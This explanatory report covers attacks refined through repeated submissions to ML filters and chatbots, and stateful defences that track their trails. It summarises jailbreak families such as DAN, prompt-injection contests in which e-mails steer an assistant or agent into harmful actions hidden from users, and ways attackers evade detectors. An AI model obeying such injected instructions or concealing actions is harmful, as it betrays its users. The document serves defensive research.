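# Attacks refined through successive submissions by many users, and how defenders can follow them

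## What it means to refine an attack by repeated submission

Many online services use machine-learning systems to decide what to let through. A malware scanner sorts dangerous files from harmless ones, an image filter looks for pictures that break a site's rules, and a chatbot answers some requests and refuses others. People trying to get something past such a system rarely succeed on the first try. They send a file, picture or prompt, look at the response, change something and send it again, a few times by hand or thousands of times with a program. The practice is older than today's AI. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words when Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many test messages a sender must submit to a filter to find one that passes. Defenders can make use of the fact that most of these failed attempts reach their own servers.

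### The terms

An *adversarial sample* is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system misjudges it or does what it should refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses nearly the same definition. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) defines the term formally for classifiers. Given a natural input x and a classifier f, the altered input x′ must get a different label, f(x′) ≠ f(x), while staying close to the original, d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures distance and ε is small. Without the closeness condition, any input with a different label would count, such as an ordinary photo of a cat when x is a photo of a dog.

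A *version* is one submitted state of an adversarial sample, and later versions are changed copies of earlier ones. All versions that descend from one starting sample form a *family*, whoever submitted them. The *trail* is the part of the family that the defender has on record, with times, accounts and verdicts. *Feedback* is whatever the submitter learns from the system's answer.

| | Malware scanner | Image filter | Chatbot |
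|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial sample | A password stealer, repackaged so that the scanner passes it | A banned photograph with a new crop and new colours | A forbidden request inside a made-up story |
| Version | Tuesday's build, sent after the scanner stopped Monday's | The third crop of the photograph | The same story with a new opening |
| Family | Every build that goes back to the first password stealer | Every crop and recolouring, including other users' | Every rewording, including those by strangers who copied it |
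| Trail | The builds that reached the vendor | The uploads still in the site's logs | The prompts and refusals in the provider's logs |
| Feedback | "Threat found", or silence | The picture appears or stays hidden | A refusal, a partial answer or a full one |

Attackers can get feedback without receiving an explicit message. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the example of an operator who infers that a network monitor has probably caught their malware because it has stopped contacting them. This feedback is slow and ambiguous. At the other extreme, the e-mail security company Proofpoint wrote its model's outputs into the headers of scanned messages, and researchers collected enough of these outputs to train an imitation of the model.

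### Submit, read, alter, resubmit

The attacker submits a version and reads the verdict. If the system blocked it, the attacker changes something, guided by what the earlier verdicts have suggested, and submits the result. If the system allowed it, the attacker may stop, or may continue in order to recover something lost in the changes, such as a sharper picture or a more complete answer. The family of versions can therefore keep growing after one is allowed. Some automated attacks on image classifiers, as Chen and colleagues describe, start with a picture that already gets the wanted label and move it step by step towards the original.

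An attacker who sees only verdicts must usually stay near earlier versions, because each verdict gives very little information and applies to exactly one input. If the attacker changes one thing and a block turns into a pass, they know that the change made the difference. After changing everything at once, they can't tell from the new verdict why the earlier version was blocked. Programs that estimate numerically which direction lowers the system's suspicion also have to sample points close to the current version, because the estimate is only accurate nearby. Chen and colleagues built their defence on this need to keep submissions close together.

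The attacker's purpose has the same effect. Lowd and Meek model it with a cost function. The sender has an ideal message, the e-mail that makes the best sales pitch, and every change to it weakens the pitch, some more than others (removing the product's name is worse than removing most other words). The sender looks for the message that passes the filter and weakens the pitch least, and that message tends to resemble the ideal one.

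Successive versions of an attack may not look alike under every measure of similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that an attacker might keep the part of an image that matters and vary the rest. Two versions would then be far apart by a crude measure but close by the right one, because the important part has hardly changed.

### Why a few tests can be enough

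An attacker who sees only whether each submission is blocked or allowed can still narrow down where the verdict changes. Suppose a sample can be varied along a scale from 0, the original, which the system blocks, to 1, a harmless variant, which it allows. The verdict changes at 0.7, but the attacker does not know this. The attacker first tests the midpoint, 0.5, which is blocked, so the border lies between 0.5 and 1. A test at 0.75 is allowed, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.75. A test at 0.625 is blocked, which narrows it to between 0.625 and 0.75. Each test halves the range, so n tests leave 1/2ⁿ of it, and ten tests leave 1/1024, or about 0.1 per cent.

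The defender can see the same arithmetic in the submissions. The second test lies a quarter of the range from the first, the third an eighth from the second, and the tenth only 1/1024 from the ninth. The submissions close in on a point, with a mix of blocks and passes around it. Few ordinary users have a reason to submit such a sequence.

Real inputs have more than one value to adjust. The small test images in Chen and colleagues' experiments consist of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a separate ten-step search along each would take about 30,000 submissions. Lee and colleagues say that attacks that use only the system's labels often need up to tens of thousands of queries. Better search methods need far fewer, and NIST puts recent ones at typically under 1,000. When the system also returns a confidence score, the number can drop further. Eykholt and colleagues ran one attack that uses these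 scores, the Square Attack, 100 times against an image classifier. It succeeded every time, after an average of 63 queries. Training the model on adversarial samples raised the average only to 72.

The dial is also a poor fit for text and software, because there is no halfway point between two words and an altered program still has to run. Lowd and Meek studied this case too, for linear filters that look only at whether each feature is present or absent. Working out whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The sender can do well without knowing this, though. If every change counts equally, a modest number of queries (polynomial in the size of the problem) is enough to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

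### What each side sees

In the simplest case, the attacker sees only the verdicts, while the defender can record each submitted version with its time, its account and the model's score. Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.50, and four successive versions score 0.93, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.53. The attacker sees four identical refusals and may well be discouraged, but the defender can see that the margin (the distance between score and threshold) has shrunk from 0.43 to 0.03, and that the next version may pass.

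This advantage exists only if the defender has kept the records and looks at them together. Even then, in Lee and colleagues' version of the problem, the defender, unlike the attacker, does not know which submissions in the stream belong to an attack, or what share of them do. The attacker may also mix in harmless queries or spread the work over several accounts.

### Defences with and without memory

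A *stateless* defence judges each submission alone, while a *stateful* one also uses earlier submissions. Most published defences have been stateless, and NIST reports that researchers have broken many of them. It also reports that detecting adversarial samples one at a time is about as hard as building a classifier that such samples cannot fool.

A stateful defence has the easier task of detecting whether someone seems to be *making* an adversarial sample. Chen and colleagues proposed the early version of this defence for image classifiers. Their system stores each account's recent queries in compressed form and measures the average distance from each new query to the nearest earlier ones. If the distance is too small, the system flags an attack and the provider closes the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would trigger a flag.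 They measure success by how many accounts an attacker must use up before getting a working sample, so a defence can be worth having even if it never makes the attack impossible.

Eykholt and colleagues give a rough idea of what memory adds. They ran the same Square Attack against the hardened classifier it had beaten in all 100 trials, but added a detector called Blacklight, which compares short codes computed from each query with those of the previous 50. The attack then succeeded in 13 trials. In the other 87, the detector caught it after about 22 queries on average. However, the attacker made no effort to hide, and other traffic could push earlier versions out of a memory of 50 queries.

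Which accounts a defender's history covers matters as much as how long the history is kept. If each account has a separate history, an attacker can send one version from each account, and no history will contain two similar entries. A history shared across accounts avoids this problem, but it can falsely match similar submissions from unrelated users. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on three public test collections, the largest with 117,577 photographs of landmarks, and found no false matches. That is encouraging, but live traffic probably contains more near-copies than research collections do. Lee and colleagues give the example of stills from a surveillance camera, which are harmless but almost identical.

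### Who is submitting

A family can arise in three ways. One person may use many accounts, to get around bans or to keep each account's history short. Several people may build on versions they share. For example, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes *JailbreakChat*, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024 and let people upload prompts for getting around a chatbot's restrictions and vote on which ones worked. Finally, a program may generate the versions, choosing each one based on the answers to earlier ones.

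Defenders can only partly tell from the records who or what is refining an attack. A program is the easiest to recognise, because it tends to send many versions in quick succession, with changes of a regular size that follow the verdicts closely. Even then, the identification is only probable, since a program can wait between submissions and a patient person can work methodically.

It is much harder to tell one person with many accounts from a group that shares its versions. Suppose a submission from account A is blocked, and an hour later account B, which has never submitted anything before, sends the same version with one change. The defender can infer that whoever runs B has seen A's version. If B's changes keep responding to verdicts that only A received, whoever runs B is seeing those verdicts too. Both observations are equally consistent with one person using both accounts and with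 two people sharing information. Submissions and verdicts can show that accounts share information and so belong to one family, but the defender needs other evidence, such as payment details or devices, to decide whether they belong to one person. Identifying the family is enough for many purposes, because the next version is just as dangerous whoever sends it. Whether it is one person or a group matters a lot when the response is to punish someone, since people who merely copied a popular prompt would otherwise share the blame for its inventor's work.

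### When there is no trail, or only part of one

All of this depends on the attacker doing the work where the defender can see it. Much refinement happens elsewhere.

An attacker can train a substitute model that roughly imitates the target, refine a sample against it offline, and submit only the result. Samples that work against one model often work against another. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect such attacks because there is no sequence of queries to examine. Lee and colleagues add that a good substitute takes substantial resources to build and needs training data close to the target's. An attacker who trains the substitute on the target's own answers leaves a partial trail, but it consists of varied, mostly innocent-looking queries rather than a chain of near-copies. If the finished sample fails on the real system, the attacker has to adjust it there, and defenders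 can follow only those later changes.

Private testing leaves a similar gap. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, reports that in May 2025 American authorities worked with Dutch and Finnish police to seize four domains. Their offerings included "counter-antivirus" services, which let criminals check whether scanners will detect their malware. The best-known service of this type was AVCheck. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says criminals disguised their malware, tested it there, and deployed it only once it went undetected. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* noted that the tests did not alert the antivirus makers. The testing service may well have a record of such work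 on its machines, but the scanner's maker cannot read it.

Someone who copies a finished prompt from a website into a chatbot leaves a single entry in the logs, with no earlier attempts. Whether the defender has the earlier versions depends on where their authors tested them and how long the logs are kept, so a lack of failed attempts in the records is weak evidence that nobody made any. Some authors also try to keep finished prompts out of view. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts in circulation, found people on the chat platform Discord asking others not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

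### Splitting a task and copying a model

Defenders can easily confuse refinement with two other kinds of attack that also use many submissions. One is the splitting attack, in which the attacker divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, collects the answers and puts them together. The parts need not resemble each other, and the system may never refuse any of them, so a search for near-copies finds nothing. The attack shows in the combination of prompts, so *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a different kind of memory, which keeps each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and assesses them together. That works only if the provider can trace the prompts to one user, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the case where it cannot.

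Model extraction means copying a model through its answers. The attacker wants the model's parameters or a working imitation of it, and so has reason to send a wide range of inputs, whereas someone refining a sample only needs to know how the system responds to inputs close to that sample. The same person may do all of these things in turn, for instance by copying a model to refine a sample offline, or by splitting a task and then rewording the one part that the chatbot refused. In the second case, the versions of the reworded part form their own family, which the defender can follow like any other.

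## What real records of refinement show

### Malware authors at a public sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computer system that runs a suspicious program and reports what the program does. Several sandboxes have been open to anyone on the web, so malware writers can upload an unfinished program to see whether it raises an alarm. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) looked for this practice in the archive of one such service, Anubis, using files from 2006 to 2013.

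The archive held 32,294,094 submissions, and very few of them could have come from an author still working on the program. Security companies and universities sent files in bulk, and many other files were already in circulation. The researchers wanted programs that an individual had uploaded before anyone had seen them elsewhere, so they removed the rest in stages.

| What the researchers kept | Submissions left |
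|---|---|
| Everything in the archive | 32,294,094 |
| Files from ordinary users, not bulk senders | 6,660,022 |
| Files absent from earlier bulk submissions | 522,699 |
| Files new to Symantec, an antivirus company | 420,750 |
| Files new to VirusTotal, a public service that runs over 50 antivirus engines | 214,321 |
| Intact programs that the sandbox could run | 184,548 |
| Programs that were not packed | 121,856 |

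Some of these steps probably removed authors too. The researchers dropped any file that Symantec found on its customers' computers within 24 hours of the upload, so someone who tested a program in the morning and released it in the afternoon could be excluded. They also dropped packed programs, whose code stays compressed or scrambled until the program runs, because they wanted to check their findings by reading the code. This removed about a third of the remaining files. Packing makes a program harder to inspect, so the authors who cared most about hiding may well be over-represented in that third.

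Malware often produces altered copies of itself automatically, so a single new file is weak evidence that someone is refining it. The researchers therefore required at least two files that showed an author's changes, which they looked for using fuzzy hashes. An ordinary hash is a short code that changes completely if one byte of the file changes, whereas a fuzzy hash stays partly the same when part of the file does. The researchers put two files in the same cluster if their fuzzy hashes scored above 70 on a similarity scale from 0 to 100 and both files had arrived within the same seven days.

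The seven-day window moved forward one day at a time, and matches formed chains. Suppose an author uploads a program on the 1st of the month, a revision on the 6th and another on the 11th. The first and last uploads never fall within the same window, but both match the one in the middle, so all three end up in one cluster. A cluster could therefore span several months. The researchers also tried windows of 2 to 15 days. Windows shorter than a week produced far fewer clusters, and longer ones brought no benefit.

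The researchers ended up with 5,972 clusters of 4.5 files on average, or about 27,000 files. More than three quarters of the candidates therefore had no close relative on record. Some of their authors may have uploaded only once, and others may have changed their files too much between versions for the hashes to match. To recover a few of these, the researchers looked for files that came from the same internet address or the same e-mail address in the same week. This attached another 10,811 files to the clusters but risked more false matches, so they used these links only when examining a suspicious cluster by hand.

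The researchers still had to distinguish malware under development from groups of files that merely looked alike. They trained a classifier on 157 randomly chosen clusters, after an expert judged that 66 showed malware development and 91 did not. The most useful clues included whether a program connected back to its submitter's own network, how similar the file names were, how many functions the versions shared and when the author had compiled them. Antivirus verdicts did not help the classifier.

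In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the examples and tests on the remaining tenth, the classifier found 97.4% of the development clusters and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. When the researchers instead trained it once on 70% of the examples and tested it on the rest, it found every development cluster but wrongly flagged 11.1% of the others. There were so few labelled clusters that a few mistakes can change the rate substantially.

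The classifier flagged 3,038 clusters, about half of the total. The researchers checked 20 of them at random and found no mistakes. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because a check of 20 would still find no mistakes about 12% of the time if one flagged cluster in ten were wrong. If the 3.7% false positive rate held across the roughly 3,000 harmless clusters, about 110 of the alerts would be false. An analyst could manage that, since Graziano and colleagues estimate that a working system would raise only two or three alerts a day.

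Antivirus engines recognised malware in 1,474 of the flagged clusters. Many of the others contained probes, small programs that collect information about the sandbox. Symantec later found 228 of the files on its customers' computers, on average 135 days after someone had uploaded them to Anubis. Some had reached more than 1,000 machines.

### Three versions in fifteen minutes

One cluster contained three versions of a trojan, a malicious program that poses as a harmless one. Windows programs normally include the time they were compiled, or turned from source code into a finished program. Malware authors can fake this time, but Graziano and colleagues found that they seldom did.

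| Version | Compiled | Submitted | Functions in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16:59:13 | 16:59:33 | 21 |
| B | 17:05:21 | 17:06:06 | 22 |
| C | 17:13:26 | 17:14:16 | 22 |

The author compiled each version less than a minute before it reached Anubis. A victim or security analyst who found the file could hardly have uploaded it that fast, so the submitter was almost certainly the author or someone working with them. The next compilation came just under six minutes after one upload and just over seven minutes after another, which is about enough time to read a report and change a few lines.

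The researchers used the function counts to decide where to look. Version B added one function and changed the function that starts the program. Together, these used timing to check whether the program was running inside the Anubis sandbox, and ended it if so. The sandbox's report confirmed this, as version A had run until the time limit, while version B stopped after five seconds. In version C, the program's author adjusted only the check's sensitivity.

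VirusTotal had no record of version A but identified version C as a common trojan. All three versions had been submitted to Anubis days before the trojan was seen anywhere else. Version A had apparently served only as a baseline, so an antivirus company that waited for malware to reach its customers would never have seen it.

In another cluster, the first four programs were nearly identical, sharing on average 169 of 172 functions. The fifth was in a different programming language, came from a different internet address and had little in common with the others on most measures. Yet its fuzzy hash matched the fourth program's perfectly, because the author had put the whole fourth program inside it. None of VirusTotal's engines recognised the first four versions as malicious, while 37 out of 50 flagged the finished fifth version. The link to the fifth revealed that the earlier versions were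 malicious too.

The researchers also found a pair of probes from a single address in France. The same submitter had sent six more programs that week. Those six fell below the similarity threshold because each tested the sandbox in a different way, so only the shared origin connected them.

Graziano and colleagues also searched the full archive for files from twelve well-known hacking campaigns. For each campaign, they found at least one file that predated its public discovery, by 44 months for the spying tool Regin. These files were already in use when they reached Anubis, and some came from large American universities, probably through automatic monitoring. They are evidence that important samples can sit unnoticed in an archive, but not that the attackers tested them there.

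### The move to private testing

Graziano and colleagues expected some malware developers to respond to their paper by switching to private checkers. Their data end in 2013, so we can't tell from them how many did. In 2025, the police operation against AVCheck, the private testing service described earlier, also took down two related crypting services, which disguise malware so that scanners miss it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, says criminals use the two kinds of service together.

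The Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, describe AVCheck as one of the largest services of its kind. They say that suspects in Operation Endgame, a wider campaign against malware suppliers, commonly used such services. The police were describing people they had investigated, so their account is weak evidence about malware authors in general, but it does suggest that private testing was routine among the more organised ones.

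The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that the authorities also seized AVCheck's database, and that e-mail addresses and other data in it linked the service to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn users. Such evidence can help identify customers, but investigators get it after customers have used the service, too late for a scanner's maker to follow the versions as they are submitted.

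### Prompts that people share

People who write jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to do what it should refuse, have done much of their work in public. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mainly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Users of these platforms had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

To find out which prompts were related, the researchers compared every pair, nearly a million in all, by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores, connected prompts that scored above 0.5, and ran an algorithm that divides such a network into groups with many connections inside and few between them. This gave 131 groups, which they call communities.

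A community only approximates a family. Edit distance measures shared wording, so it cannot show who copied whom. It would miss a version whose author kept the idea but rewrote the text, and it might group two prompts because both borrowed the same passage from a third. The grouping also depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by experiment.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, so most showed no refinement publicly. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for over 100 days and shared an average of nine prompts each. The most productive account refined and posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. It started with GPT-3.5 and moved to newer models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard, as they came out. It also took part in discussions about strategy, so others could build on its work without testing failed versions themselves.

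About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones involved 24 accounts across seven sources and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and vary a prompt once it has proved effective. If that is right, a large public family consists mostly of versions people made after an early success, whereas authors made the versions in the Anubis clusters while preparing for one.

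The best-known family began with DAN, short for "do anything now", which asks the chatbot to play a character without rules. The researchers first saw it on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. New families typically reached websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. From September 2023, however, prompt-sharing websites supplied about three quarters of new jailbreaks. One family from Discord, where some authors asked others to keep prompts private, took 142 days to reach Reddit. A defender who watches only the open web may therefore learn of a prompt months after people start using it.

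The prompts also changed along with the chatbot. Jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts, and their average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. The timing is consistent with authors adding text to get past each update, but doesn't prove that they did. In the researchers' own tests, the November version reduced the success rate of about 71% of the jailbreaks to below 0.1. Yet rewording a tenth of the text in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. The safeguard apparently recognised particular wordings, which gives attackers good reason to keep old prompts and alter them slightly.

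People post the versions they think are worth sharing and usually leave out the failed drafts that a provider would find in its logs.

Evidence from later models suggests that the number of those drafts has grown. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that, in testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though testers eventually broke every system. Testers may spend many of those hours thinking rather than submitting prompts, but seven hours of trying against a live system should still leave a much longer trail than ten minutes.

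### Contests that log the failures

Contests supply the failed drafts that public posts lack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated e-mail assistant. Each entrant wrote an e-mail with instructions meant for the assistant instead of its user. The entrant won a level if the e-mail reached the assistant, got past any detector and made the assistant send a particular message to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instructions in material that the system reads on someone else's behalf.

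After each submission, entrants learned which of these steps had worked, though they could not see what the assistant had written. This feedback was more helpful than a plain refusal, because a team whose e-mail had got past the detector but had not triggered the message knew which part to work on next.

The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and logged 461,640 submissions, each with a time and team number. The submissions contained only 208,095 different texts, presumably because teams sent the same e-mail at more than one of the 64 levels. Anyone who counts submissions in a trail needs to separate these repeats from new versions, because a repeat at another level may be a test of how widely a finished attack works.

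Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the first phase succeeded completely, in large part because disguising an instruction well enough to fool a detector often made it too vague for the assistant to follow. About 19% of the e-mails that the detectors caught would have made the assistant send a message, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. Lowd and Meek's spammers had the same problem when removing telltale words weakened their sales pitch.

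Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many submissions a team made before its first success at a level. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 159 against TaskTracker, a detector that examines the assistant's internal activity for signs that it has changed tasks. Against a second language model acting as a judge, it was 506. Teams varied widely: for the judge, the standard deviation was 948, almost twice the average. A few very persistent teams must have raised the average, and most teams probably needed fewer attempts. The averages also leave out teams that gave up. Even so, they suggest that a defender with a reasonably good detector would often have dozens or hundreds of failed versions to examine before the first success.

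Before the second phase, the organisers strengthened the detectors and the assistant's instructions, and added a blocklist that recognised first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. Teams could no longer get far by revising their old e-mails. The researchers later ran the same detectors on attacks from both phases, counting only e-mails that made the assistant act. The original text classifier recognised 60% of the first-phase attacks but only 43% of the second-phase ones, while an early version of TaskTracker recognised 76% and 90%, respectively. The attackers had apparently responded to the new defences by avoiding suspicious wording, but what they wanted the assistant to do stayed the same and remained visible in its internal activity.

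The organisers changed so many things at once that they cannot attribute the second phase's lower success rate to any one change. They report that nobody in that phase beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the contest's two assistants.

The attacks were varied, too. One clustering method sorted the distinct texts into 198 groups by wording but left 92,615 of the texts, almost 45%, ungrouped. As in the Anubis archive, a large share of the material wasn't obviously related to anything else. This may be partly due to the method, which requires dense groups, but defenders can't assume that every version will have a near-copy.

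The records carry a team number, so it is clear which versions came from the same team. Similar e-mails from different teams are harder to interpret, because the teams may have talked to each other, started from the same published example or had the same idea independently. The main text of *LLMail-Inject* mentions a live leaderboard but no access to other teams' e-mails, and a leaderboard shows only that someone has beaten a level. Prizes for solving levels early also gave teams a reason not to share their attacks.

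Abdelnabi and colleagues mention a similar, earlier effort called Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a language model to reveal a secret. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest in March and April 2025, in which entrants attacked 22 models that acted as agents, meaning they could use tools and carry out tasks. Entrants received immediate feedback so that they could revise their attacks quickly.

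The organisers of a later contest on the same platform also recorded what entrants tried before making a formal submission. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 464 entrants who attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then reply to its user without revealing it. Entrants could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it formally. With exact repeats removed, the log contained 271,588 attempts, 67,634 formal submissions and 8,648 successes. That is about four attempts for every submission, so a log of formal submissions alone would have left out most of the refinement.

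For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in step with the number of attempts, so the overall success rate stayed roughly flat during the contest. Entrants may still have been learning, because someone who had beaten one scenario could move to a new one and start failing again, and neither change would be visible in the totals. A small number of skilled entrants also had an outsized influence on the results. To see refinement, a defender has to follow individual attack families, since several can get steadily closer to success while the rate across all traffic stays flat.

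Some of the attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. A family of attacks that starts with one target may therefore continue at another provider, whose defenders will see only the later versions.

All of this evidence comes from people who had permission to attack and usually had more information than an outsider would. Entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action would count as a success. In *LLMail-Inject*, the organisers explained how each defence worked. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, which does not measure how often real attacks happen.

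The lack of consequences probably matters more for the study of trails. Failed attempts in *LLMail-Inject* carried no penalty, so teams had no reason to wait between submissions, spread them over several accounts or hide them among harmless messages. Prizes also affected where teams put their effort. Harder levels earned more, and the log has more attempts where the points were worth the effort, which may have little to do with what criminals want. Since almost everyone in a contest is attacking, defenders need ordinary traffic to learn how many innocent users would produce a similar series of near-copies.

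### Programs that learn from their own attempts

Davies and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that their automated search for a jailbreak was hard to stop in any single interaction but triggered many flags while it ran. UK AISI therefore advises defenders to look for suspicious patterns across whole batches of traffic.

A program that learns from its results may also start to repeat itself. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied how this happens by training one language model to attack another. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 forbidden requests. The target answered them, and a third model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The attacker received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, with no added reward for originality.

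Training then made the successful prompts more likely. The strength of the push depended on how unusual the success was within its group of 16:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 prompts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one prompt succeeds, it gets nearly +4, so a rare success strongly influences what the attacker writes next. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

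To measure variety, Tava used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. At regular intervals the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test requests, and Tava calculated the average distance between prompts for the same request. Tava then divided this by the average distance before training, which gives a score that starts at 1 and falls as the prompts become more alike. Tava ran the experiment in three ways.

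| Set-up | Variety after 12 iterations | Variety after 24 | Attacks that succeed after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target retrained on successful attacks | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target never retrained | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target retrained, attacker learns at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

Before training, about 4% of the attacks succeeded. All success figures come from tests against the original, untrained target, so that the three set-ups are comparable. Retraining the target delayed the loss of variety by about six iterations but did not prevent it. In the last few iterations with the retrained target, 83% to 88% of the attacker's prompts began with the same four words.

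The attacker's range of prompts seems to have narrowed because it was rewarded for successful prompts, which were more alike than the full set in every iteration. A prompt whose closest predecessor had succeeded was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other prompts. Tava did not directly test whether the rewards caused the narrowing, which would have required measuring how much each training step raised the probability of particular prompts.

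With the retrained target, the variety of the attacker's prompts first rose, reaching 1.14 at the seventh iteration. By the eighth iteration, the attacker could succeed at least once in eight tries on 92% of the test requests, and its prompts were still more varied than at the start. A monitor that waited for the attempts to become similar would therefore have raised the alarm long after the first successes.

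The amount of convergence found also depends on the measure. Tava found convergence in the prompts' embeddings and opening words, but almost no change in the three-word sequences they shared, because prompts for the same request had very few such sequences in common at any stage of training. Part of the convergence is due to the prompts growing longer during training. Adjusting for length raises the final score for the retrained target from 0.55 to 0.68.

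Tava ran each set-up only once, and chance plays a large part in these experiments. Two of the set-ups were identical for the first two iterations, but their variety scores still differed by 0.16 at that point. One model judged all the attacks, with no human check, and one embedding model measured all the distances. The results also don't carry over directly to people, who can get bored with an approach or read about a new one. The narrowing may be avoidable even for programs. Tava's attacker had no reason to look for anything new once it had a formula that worked, and other researchers have built attackers that are rewarded for differing from their past attempts.

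## Recording submissions and measuring how alike they are

Tava's attack prompts grew more alike when compared by embedding, but hardly at all when compared by shared three-word sequences. Whether a defender can find a trail similarly depends on what they record about each submission and how they measure how alike two records are. They have to decide both before the attack.

### What to record

| What the defender records | Why |
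|---|---|
| Fingerprint or embedding | To find earlier submissions that resemble this one |
| Time | To put versions in order and see how fast they come |
| Account | To see who received which answer |
| Verdict | To know what the submitter learned |
| Internal score | To calculate the margin, which the submitter usually cannot see |
| Version of the model and filter | To tell the submitter's progress from changes in the system |

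The defender should record the filter's version with each score, because an update can change how the filter scores the same picture. Suppose a filter scores a picture at 0.60 on Monday and blocks it, then scores a slightly cropped copy at 0.45 on Tuesday and lets it through. The crop may have made the difference, or the provider may have updated the filter overnight. An analyst who still has both pictures can run them through the same filter, but if the analyst has only fingerprints, the version number is the only sign that the two scores may not be comparable. The defender should also record which fingerprinting method produced each code, because two methods can give the same picture quite different codes.

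An image's fingerprint takes up far less space than the image itself. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150,000 bytes, while the fingerprints in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) take at most 1,600 bytes and the embeddings in Chen and colleagues' detector take 512. Chen and colleagues calculated the storage needed for a user who sends 1,800 images a minute, the limit on Google's image service at the time, continuously for 100 hours. The 10.8 million embeddings would fill 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider at most $0.14 a month. For text, an embedding of 512 four-byte numbers takes as much space as about 350 words of English. Many prompts are therefore smaller than their embeddings, and the reason to keep only the embedding is privacy.

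Chen and colleagues also give privacy as a reason, since keeping users' pictures longer than necessary creates a risk for those users. A fingerprint reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), researchers could tell what sort of object a picture showed from its code in Apple's NeuralHash, an image hash, while the codes of Microsoft's PhotoDNA resisted that kind of test. Embeddings probably deserve at least as much care, because they are designed to preserve what a submission is about. A provider might keep the content only until someone has reviewed any flag on it, and keep the fingerprint longer.

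### How long to keep it

A defender can delete records after a fixed time or after a fixed number of newer submissions. Chen and colleagues compared the two by imagining an attacker who knows exactly when the detector is about to fire and wants to finish with a single account. The attack that was hardest for their detector to catch set off 97 flags on average. If the provider keeps records for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait that long 97 times, or a little over 400 days. If the provider keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can submit unrelated pictures until the earlier queries are deleted. This takes about 970,000 queries, which would have cost about $1,500 at 2019 prices, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended system. A time limit is therefore harder to get around for an attacker who has money but is unwilling to wait.

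Blacklight clears its whole memory every day or two. In an earlier version of *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes after the memory is cleared. The fastest of their five attacks needed 1,092 resets on average, which would take about three years at one reset a day. That attack needed more than a thousand queries, while the Square Attack averaged 63 in Eykholt and colleagues' trials. At the same pace of roughly one answered query a day, the Square Attack would finish in about two months.

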